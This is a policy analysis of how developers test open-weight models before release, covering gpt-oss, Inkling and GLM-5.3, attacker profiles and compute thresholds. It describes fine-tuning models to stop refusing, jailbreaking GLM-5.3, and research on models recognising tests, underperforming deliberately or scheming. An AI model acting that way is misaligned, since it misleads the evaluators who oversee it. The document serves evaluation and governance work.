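OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that OpenAI asked before releasing the models. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyber. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

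Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialised data, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal methods on a nearly finished version of the model. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

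The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology tasks, with extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, but it still could not match experts at finding such mistakes.

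The researchers compared this worst-case copy with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. To make the comparison fair, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the copy was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1.

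The copy was generally the best open model, though often by a small margin. The researchers had tested the other open models without a browser. When they tested gpt-oss the same way, another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

OpenAI had not fine-tuned those rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little risk, it makes that conclusion more believable, but it doesn't show that the total risk was low.

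The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way, yet the two models did about equally well at biology. Filtering the data is a safeguard that would have survived publication, but it seems to have had little effect here. Other researchers have had more success with filtering, so how a developer does it probably matters.

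For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find hidden text. They tested it on harder puzzles from professional competitions and on five simulated networks. The training improved its puzzle scores only slightly, within the margin of error, and its scores remained below o3's. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

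Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

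OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in either field even after this training, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They called their results noisy and warned that small additions from successive releases could accumulate.

They also wrote that the best models at the time were still much less skilled at hacking than human experts. That was a reasonable finding in August 2025, but a year later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can write working browser exploits.

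### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method while there was still time to change it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI would consider only improvements that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could make within 14 working days. It counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight.

The review improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI discovered that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran every model again. The correction mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten experts.

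OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so METR never learned what score would have counted as High. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model but cannot check whether it passed. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an early draft of the study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

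Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for using a moving target tied to internal frameworks and for deciding without external oversight. The first criticism is sound, because the comparison with existing models gets easier to pass as those models improve. The second needs some qualification, because METR and SecureBio influenced the work. But neither could have stopped the release, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to go ahead. Transformer adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

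### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

On July 15, 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on July 30. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published the next day, explains the company's reasoning. The company had run its own tests, given four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and carried out a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do.

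The internal tests covered the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Testers also made directly harmful requests and observed how the models behaved when given tools. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. Without the harmless requests, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. On all these tests, the results were similar to those of other open models.

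The outside organisations tested Inkling for different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable people, such as users at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get it to give dangerous help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised a test. All four worked with the model itself, whereas METR had reviewed OpenAI's methods through documents, transcripts and a meeting.

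According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without them. The company found that Inkling's capabilities relevant to loss of control were materially below those of frontier models. It concluded that Inkling posed no risk of materially helping attackers beyond what open models already offered.

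The card reports that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests if the user presents them as role-play or asks indirectly. Thinking Machines recommends that customers add filters to catch such requests. That is good advice for a company worried about its own users, but it won't stop an attacker, who can run the model without filters.

The safety scores in the card are for the model as published. On FORTRESS, a benchmark with both adversarial and harmless requests, Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial ones and 95.9% on the harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1%, which suggests that it resists attacks better but also refuses many harmless requests. Such scores help a business choose a model, but they are much less useful for judging what an attacker could do with the weights. The card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals.

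The case for release rested mainly on what people could already download. Thinking Machines says its models are not the most capable at the frontier. In its own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, its model Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Someone who wanted help with a long computing task could already download a better model, although a general benchmark is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

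Thinking Machines did not think this comparison was sufficient, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Accessibility is a concern with Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it beat the larger Inkling on several benchmarks, including a programming test, and its compressed version can run on one high-end chip, while Inkling needs four. The company tested the smaller model separately and reached the same conclusion.

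A developer can't test every small version that others will make. Hadley (2026), who directs a programme that tests AI models for terrorist misuse, notes that distillation can produce a compact version that runs on cheaper machines and retains much of the original's ability. Testers of a very large model therefore can't assume that only people with a data centre will use its abilities.

### Which attacker should the test imitate?

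OpenAI's result depends on the attacker it chose. A poorer one would have got less out of gpt-oss, and a government laboratory might have got more. Zhang argues that developers should specify the attacker before they begin testing. His taxonomy, which he wrote with open-weight models particularly in mind, describes an attacker by six attributes:

| Attribute | What a developer would have to specify |
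|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | How well the attacker can use and modify AI models |
| Prior domain knowledge | What the attacker already knows about, say, virology |
| Organisational capacity | Whether the attacker works alone or with an organised group |
| Operational infrastructure | What equipment and facilities the attacker has |
| Financial capacity | How much the attacker can spend |
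| Time horizon | How long the attacker can keep trying |

Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. He compares setting them in advance to writing an analysis plan before a medical trial. Without such a plan, a developer could look at the results and then decide that only the attackers who had failed were worth worrying about.

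The choice of attacker also affects the choice of test. A trial with novices is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same model. An expert may get dangerous answers out of it by asking questions that a novice would not think of. If two developers describe their attackers in the same terms, outsiders can at least see whether their results are comparable. Zhang does not say how much risk is acceptable, so the taxonomy does not set a pass mark.

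Describing one attacker at a time could still miss an important case involving two people. OpenAI imagined an attacker who was an expert in machine learning, while its High threshold for biology covers help to novices. An expert could modify the model and post it online, and a novice could then download it without knowing how to train anything. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals removed have appeared since the model's release.

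The person who modifies the model may not mean any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. OpenAI's study did not cover this scenario. A developer using Zhang's taxonomy would have to profile both the start-up and the people who might misuse its model.

### How often developers run such tests

Few developers of open models seem to test as thoroughly as OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most testing practices suit closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four practices, numbered PE1 to PE4, to address those risks, and call this approach proportional evaluation.

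They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family followed all four practices, and most followed none. The period includes the release of gpt-oss but ends before Inkling's.

The review is strong evidence that voluntary testing of this kind had not become normal practice by spring 2026. It also means that buyers and governments usually have no worst-case result to look at, whether or not the model is safe. The count does not show that the other 36 families were dangerous. Some models may have been too weak for a missing test to matter much, and outsiders can't count tests that developers don't publish. UK AISI has likewise noted that the public knows little about how developers evaluate the safeguards on open-weight models.

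### What a passed test can't rule out

A test measures what a model can do with the tools and training methods available at the time. If better agent software appears later, the developer of an open model can repeat the test but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. By March 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month, so a worrying result then would have come too late for a very large number of copies.

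This problem shrinks as better open models come out. An attacker in late 2026 could improve gpt-oss with new software, but would probably do better to start with GLM-5.3. The most dangerous model is therefore one that is ahead of every other open model at release and stays useful to attackers as the tools around it improve.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do today. A determined attacker could try methods that Wallace and colleagues did not. They admit that their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple agent software, although other researchers had got better results by splitting a job among several agents. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

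*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that many models trained to comply with every request become sycophantic, incoherent or hard to steer, and some start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the training. Testers who remove a model's refusals clumsily may mistake this damage for a lack of ability. That mistake is less likely with OpenAI's copy, which kept its general benchmark scores. Because removing refusals can change other behaviour too, tests of the published model's behaviour may not apply to the modified versions that people share.

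Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, one resembling normal use and the other hinting at a test. They then checked whether a simple statistical tool could tell the two apart from the numbers inside the model. The tool did this better on larger models, and the improvement followed a regular curve.

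A model that recognises a test may not behave any differently, and the largest model in the experiment had only a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3. But if a model does behave better during tests, its developer will overestimate how well it behaves the rest of the time. Fine-tuning helps somewhat when testers are measuring ability, because rewarding success makes it harder for the model to underperform deliberately. It helps much less when they are measuring behaviour, because they want to know what the model does when nobody is rewarding it for anything in particular.

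Even an accurate score can be a poor measure of real harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins, such as correcting a laboratory procedure, and a model that can correct a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. Low scores can be more informative than high ones. Wallace and colleagues say that doing well in a simulated network would not prove that a model had reached High capability, but doing poorly strongly suggests that it lacks skills needed for an independent attack.

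Fewer models now score low on tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". It could still release Opus 4.6 and rely on monitoring and filters to reduce the risk. An open developer with the same uncertain result would have to decide whether to release its model without being able to rely on those safeguards.

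### Who should run the tests?

Developers have the best access to the model and the strongest reason to want it to pass. Outsiders are more independent, but their position depends on whether they test before or after publication.

| Tester | Example | When the results came | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI on gpt-oss | Before release | It judged its own model against an unpublished pass mark |
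| Reviewer invited by the developer | METR on gpt-oss | Advice before release, public account in October 2025 | Narrow scope, and OpenAI had to approve the account |
| Independent tester | SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | After release | Too late to affect the release |
| Government | CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3 | Four days before the weights were due | Limited money, and governments have interests of their own |

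Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can test the model without asking permission or signing a nondisclosure agreement. This makes open models easier than closed ones to examine independently, but only after the developer has made the most important decision, whether to release the weights. Early access solves this timing problem but makes testers depend on the developer, who chooses them and can limit what they examine or publish. A developer could easily reduce that dependence by publishing its pass mark before testing begins and letting testers report their findings without its approval.

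Governments don't depend on developers for business, and they may know things about weapons that they can't share with a company. They can also work quickly. CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, but they tested only one kind of danger, and a study of what hostile fine-tuning could add would probably have taken longer. The US government's new voluntary review would not fill the gap, because it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

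The burden of testing limits all of these methods. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a proposal for weighing that burden against the risk a test assesses. It counts computing, staff effort and disruption to a company's systems or launch. Hostile fine-tuning is especially demanding because testers have to train the model as well as question it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies this as an obstacle to checking the thousands of open models and modified versions that already exist.

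Removing a model's refusals and repeating the standard tests costs thousands of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. Imitating OpenAI's well-funded attacker could cost millions. Ten such studies at $1 million each would use two-thirds of CAISI's $15 million budget. A government would probably have to let developers do the most expensive training, then examine the records and rerun a sample of the tests on the modified model.

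## Which models should have to be tested?

Imitating a well-funded attacker would be too expensive to do for every uploaded model, so a testing rule needs a threshold. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wanted tests for "all sufficiently capable models" but did not define "sufficiently capable". Lawmakers could define it by the amount of computing used in training, by scores on general benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities, or by comparison with other models.

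| Type of threshold | What it measures | Who can check it | When the developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetical operations used in training | The developer exactly, outsiders roughly | Before training starts |
| General benchmarks | Ordinary work such as programming | Anyone who can use the model | During training or days after it |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Harmful skills such as writing exploits | Specialists with good tools | Days or weeks after training |
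| Relative position | Distance from the best closed or open model | Anyone who can use both models | At release, because rivals keep improving |

GLM-5.3 is a good model to try these thresholds on because Z.ai did not train it from scratch. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a base model to carry out tasks. As Z.ai did more post-training, the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A good threshold would have led to a new test before Z.ai released the weights in August.

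### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, while President Biden's executive order and California's SB 53 set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that computing power is an attractive measure because people can count it, detect it and restrict access to it, and because few companies make the chips. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, since it has to book the machines.

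For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate. Multiply the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. (Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.) Z.ai and Tsinghua University published the necessary figures for GLM-5, the first model in the series, in *GLM-5* (2026). It has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion for any one token, and its base model learned from 28.5 trillion tokens:

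*6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations*

The total for GLM-5.3 is higher by an unknown amount. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that GLM-5.2 changed the architecture, which may have required extra training. The model card also does not give the computing used for post-training. To cross 10<sup>25</sup>, Z.ai would have needed another 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly enough to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice answers and learn from them. That is a lot of practice, but Z.ai said that scaling post-training was "all we did". Even if post-training had used as much computing as the base model, the total would be about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. GLM-5.3 was therefore almost certainly below 10<sup>26</sup> and probably below 10<sup>25</sup>.

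A law would also have to specify what to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises this problem for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. GLM-5 is one such model. If a regulator put all 744 billion of its weights into the formula, the result would be 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above both legal thresholds, although the computers performed fewer.

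A line at 10<sup>25</sup> would miss many other open models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and several others each took between 4 and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 on Epoch's index of general ability. xAI's Grok 4, released five months earlier, scored 147 and, by a speculative estimate, used more than 100 times as much computing. The original GPT-4 scored only 126 but would need testing because it is above the line.

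A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Outsiders can check compute only roughly. When a developer keeps its figures private, Epoch AI often infers them from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another 22 that were probably below that level but might not be.

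Training compute leaves out the computing done when people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing legal thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on that computing. Yet Kimi K3 solved 36 exploit-writing tasks when Z.ai allowed it two hours for each, and 70 when it allowed six hours.

### General benchmarks

Developers routinely run general benchmarks, so a threshold based on them would add little work. But general scores are a poor guide to a particular danger. In Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.3% and 88.2%. On ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, they scored 32.2% and 54.4%. No Terminal-Bench threshold could have singled out GLM-5.3 for its greater hacking ability.

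The result can also depend on who runs the benchmark. Z.ai reported a score of 81.0% for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Thinking Machines reported 82.7%. A threshold of 82% would have covered the model under Thinking Machines' figure but not Z.ai's.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 81% and 89% on version 2.1, which makes them hard to tell apart. On the harder version 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6% and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%. A legislature that had written version 2.1 into law would have missed most of that improvement. Companies also train their models for the tests. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind.

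### Dangerous-capability tests

A test of whether a model can write exploits measures the ability that worries people, so it has the best chance of picking out the right models. It is also harder to run well. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 higher than Z.ai did on ExploitBench but lower on ExploitGym. A threshold of 57% on ExploitBench, or of 12% on ExploitGym, would have covered the model under one tester's score and exempted it under the other's.

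These differences can arise without bad faith, but a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could easily get a low score by using poor tools or stopping the tests early. A regulator would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. The methods are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the extra help that AI gives people.

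Official results can also arrive too late. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, 22 days later.

### Position relative to other models

A relative threshold would cover any model that comes close to the best closed models, or any that beats the best open one. Nobody has to update it as models improve, and comparing a new model with existing open ones fits the idea of marginal risk. But the threshold could cover a largely harmless model, as GPT-2 was, because it is the best of its day, and miss a dangerous model that is some way behind the best.

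The comparison also depends on which models it includes. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the best closed models are better than those the public can use. Z.ai cannot compare its model with these unreleased ones. Even comparisons between public models are imprecise. GPT-5.5 scored 8 points more than GLM-5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, a gap equivalent to about four months of progress, but the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

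### GLM-5.3 and the four thresholds

The next table compares GLM-5.3 with the model it replaced. The benchmark scores are Z.ai's own. UK AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI estimated the lags in hacking.

| Measure | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Would it have shown the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Below | Below | No |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Probably below | Probably below | Probably not |
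| Terminal-Bench 2.1, general computer work | 81.0% | 88.2% | Weakly |
| CyberGym, finding flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | Weakly |
| ExploitBench, writing browser exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | Yes |
| ExploitGym, exploits written within six hours | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | Yes |
| Lag behind the best closed models | 4–7 months | About 4, or 6–7 | No |
| Best open model for hacking when released | Yes | Yes | No, but both would need testing |

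The two exploit-writing tests show the change most clearly. CyberGym also tests hacking, but it measures how well a model finds flaws, and GLM-5.2 was already good at that. A regulator using only CyberGym would have seen a modest improvement.

GLM-5.3 was apparently no closer to the best closed models than GLM-5.2 had been, because closed models had also improved. Its lag was unremarkable, even though anyone could now download a model more than twice as good at writing exploits. A rule requiring tests of each new best open model would have worked better. It would have covered GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within three months, without anyone having to predict which would be dangerous.

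### How to choose without testing everything

Using a capability threshold to decide which models need a capability test is circular, because only the test can show whether a model meets the threshold. The usual answer is to screen many models with a simple measure and fully test only the few it flags. *Beyond Training* supports using compute for this screen, as NTIA did in 2024.

A screen should err on the side of flagging too many models, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a miss could put a dangerous model on the internet permanently. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is therefore too high for open models. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would have covered GLM-5.3 and the other leading open models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated.

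Legislators could also count post-training computation separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the thresholds in proposed international agreements, including one agreement that would prohibit post-training that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Requiring a short test above that threshold would be much less drastic than a ban. Z.ai probably crossed it with GLM-5.3, since about 300 billion tokens of practice answers would have been enough.

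The next stage could be a short test of dangerous capabilities on a copy that no longer refuses requests. Suppose developers release 40 models a year above a low compute line, and four of them are dangerous. Screening all 40 at $5,000 each costs $200,000. If the screen flags eight, and a full test costs $1 million, the total is $8.2 million, compared with $40 million for fully testing every model. But if the screen has a 90% chance of flagging each dangerous model, it still has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four. These numbers are invented, but because a screen can miss dangerous models, a government should also run full tests on a few of the models that pass.

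Tse and colleagues recommend another trigger, under which developers would repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, use of tools or manner of release. This rule would have required new cyber tests of GLM-5.3 regardless of how much computing it used. It would need to define "material", though, because Z.ai released a new version about every two months in 2026.

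### Start-ups, universities and modified models

Amodei welcomes proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia". That phrase combines an exemption for weak models with one for small developers, but the two can cover different models. The GLM-5 report lists Tsinghua University alongside Z.ai. Thinking Machines is a start-up, but its Inkling model has 975 billion weights. A law that exempted universities or start-ups regardless of their models' capability could exempt some of the most capable open models.

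A revenue limit has the same weakness, since a company can publish a powerful model before it earns much. If reports that Z.ai's annualised revenue has reached $1 billion are right, it would be above the $500 million limit in SB 53, but a newer company with an equally good model might not be. It makes more sense to exempt models by capability and help small developers with the cost of testing, for example by having a government agency run the tests for free. Tse and colleagues would require only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the frontier, whoever makes them.

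Modified versions need a different exemption. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Testing each would be wasteful. If the original developer has tested a copy with its refusals removed and extra training in dangerous skills, that test covers most of the versions others are likely to make.

Exempting fine-tuned models from testing is harder to justify when a company adds a great deal of new ability. GLM-5.3 is a retrained version of an older base model. If an unrelated company had done the same work on GLM-5.2, a blanket exemption would have let it publish the result untested. Companies do build on one another's models this way, as the maker of Cursor did with Moonshot's.

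A limit on the computing used for the modification could separate these cases. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the $4,400 that Fasano and colleagues spent removing GLM-5.3's refusals would buy about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Reaching 10<sup>23</sup> would cost about $170,000, more than most hobbyists or small firms would spend. SB 1047 would have exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. At these prices, $10 million buys nearly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost as many as GLM-5's entire base training used, so the threshold was far too high to cover retraining like Z.ai's.

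The European Union uses a broader standard. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They add that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

### One line, two lines or none

Open and closed models could face the same threshold, or open ones could face a lower threshold because nobody can recall them. In their framework of November 2026, Tse and colleagues argue for a lower one. They ask developers to weigh four things:

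- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when its environment, threats and capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment harder to oversee and gives the model to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups all at once. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability, measured on the released version. They acknowledge that open weights can also strengthen resilience by helping defenders, which might raise thresholds over time.

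They don't say how much lower the threshold should be. A rough answer depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If those safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, an open model poses about the same risk as a closed one when its attacks succeed a tenth as often as the closed model's would without safeguards. If they stop only half, the open model's attacks would have to succeed half as often. A fixed gap between the two thresholds would be wrong whenever safeguards improved or somebody found a new way around them.

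A regulator could also count the same risk twice by testing an open model with its refusals removed and then applying a lower threshold because people can remove them. It would be simpler to set one limit, for both open and closed models, on what an attacker can get from a model. Testers would attack a closed model with its safeguards in place, and an open model after removing whatever an attacker could remove. An open model would usually reach the limit at a lower level of underlying ability.

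This limit is for deciding which models are safe enough to release. The threshold for deciding which models to test can be the same for open and closed models if it is low. Testing would then determine whether open models pose more risk, as Amodei wants.

The remaining option is to exempt open models altogether, as the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does. Lambert makes the best argument for this. He says a developer's precautions barely matter once open weights are coming, because if one company does not publish a model with these abilities, another will. But a few months' delay can help defenders, as the Firefox repairs showed. An exemption would also let a company avoid testing by publishing its model's weights, the one form of release it cannot reverse.

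### Who draws the line?

Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of their four dimensions, without a separate test for each. This is realistic, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of managing such risks. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the same model "without meaningful safeguards", and the framework contains no number that could settle the disagreement.

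Critics object that vague thresholds give power to whoever interprets them. An official could delay a model from a company the government dislikes. Large developers can also influence the interpretation, because they have the most experience of testing and can spare staff to help write the standards. The common testing protocols that OpenAI wants from Congress, according to Stanciuc, could favour tests that such companies already know how to pass. This is a strong objection to a law that requires testing for "sufficiently capable" models and leaves an agency to decide what that means.

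A precise threshold also has problems. GLM-5.3 was probably trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a threshold at that level would probably miss it. A developer that knows every question on a test can train its model to score just under the limit. Legislators could instead name the dangers in the law and require an agency to publish numerical limits and testing conditions on a fixed schedule, while keeping some of the test tasks secret. Developers would need a deadline for the agency's decisions and a right to appeal them. Officials would still choose the limits, but they would have to do so publicly and before they knew whose model would be affected.

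## What can a developer do if a model fails the test?

A developer whose open-weight model fails the test can delay release while defenders prepare, let people use the model without downloading it, or try to remove the dangerous ability and test again. How well these options work affects how burdensome a testing rule is, since the public loses less from a failed test if people can still use the model in some other form.

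### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

A developer can delay releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, it wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai planned to have selected security partners evaluate the model first in controlled settings. It would then release the weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards.

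Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons. Wagner saw the delay as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge of the company, but anyone could refute Wagner's claim about precedent by naming an earlier case.

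Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Most of these safeguards protect only a hosted service. To keep the sensitive functions from people who downloaded the weights, Z.ai would have had to publish a weaker model, and it doesn't seem to have done so. Pogorelec reports that Irregular got its strong results with the officially released version. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

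Only one of the measures, the training to reject malicious tasks, would come with the downloaded weights. It seems to have made little difference in realistic attack exercises. CAISI had found that the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's refusals of openly malicious requests. Z.ai may still have improved the refusals from a lower starting point, but outsiders can't tell because the model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes neither the safety assessment nor any resulting changes.

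The delay also gave Z.ai's partners a head start. It added about 7% to 12% to defenders' preparation time, which UK AISI had estimated at four to seven months. Z.ai has not said how many flaws its partners found and fixed in those weeks. On the day the delay began, it claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, so that count does not include flaws found during the delay.

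Critics who call such delays cosmetic could also point out that two weeks is about normal for Chinese companies, by RedMonk's count. The delay also did not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already released the 320 billion weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, while the full model's weights were still to come. Flash is the version that wrote a working attack on a known Chrome bug in Anthropic's study. The full model has 753 billion weights, which Z.ai published on August 28 under a different licence, according to the German site KIberblick in *GLM-5.3*.

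The evidence therefore supports the critics on the safeguards but not entirely on the head start, which was small but real. A longer delay would help only if defenders used the time, so a developer could tie the release to events instead of a date, for example by waiting until its partners' most serious fixes have reached users. It would also need a deadline, because some software never gets fixed, and a provision for ending the wait early if a rival published an equally capable model.

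### Widening access in stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab proposes the more general policy that a developer should repeatedly "choose the most open option the evidence supports". This evidence includes what harmful tasks the model can complete, what happens if someone removes its guardrails, and whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. Because these defences can improve, a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later, even if the model itself doesn't change.

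Before publishing the weights, the developer could give vetted defenders access to the model, offer it through a monitored programming interface, or host fine-tuning for customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that partial access lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans while they still can. Hosted fine-tuning, for instance, could show which kinds of ordinary business data weaken a model's refusals.

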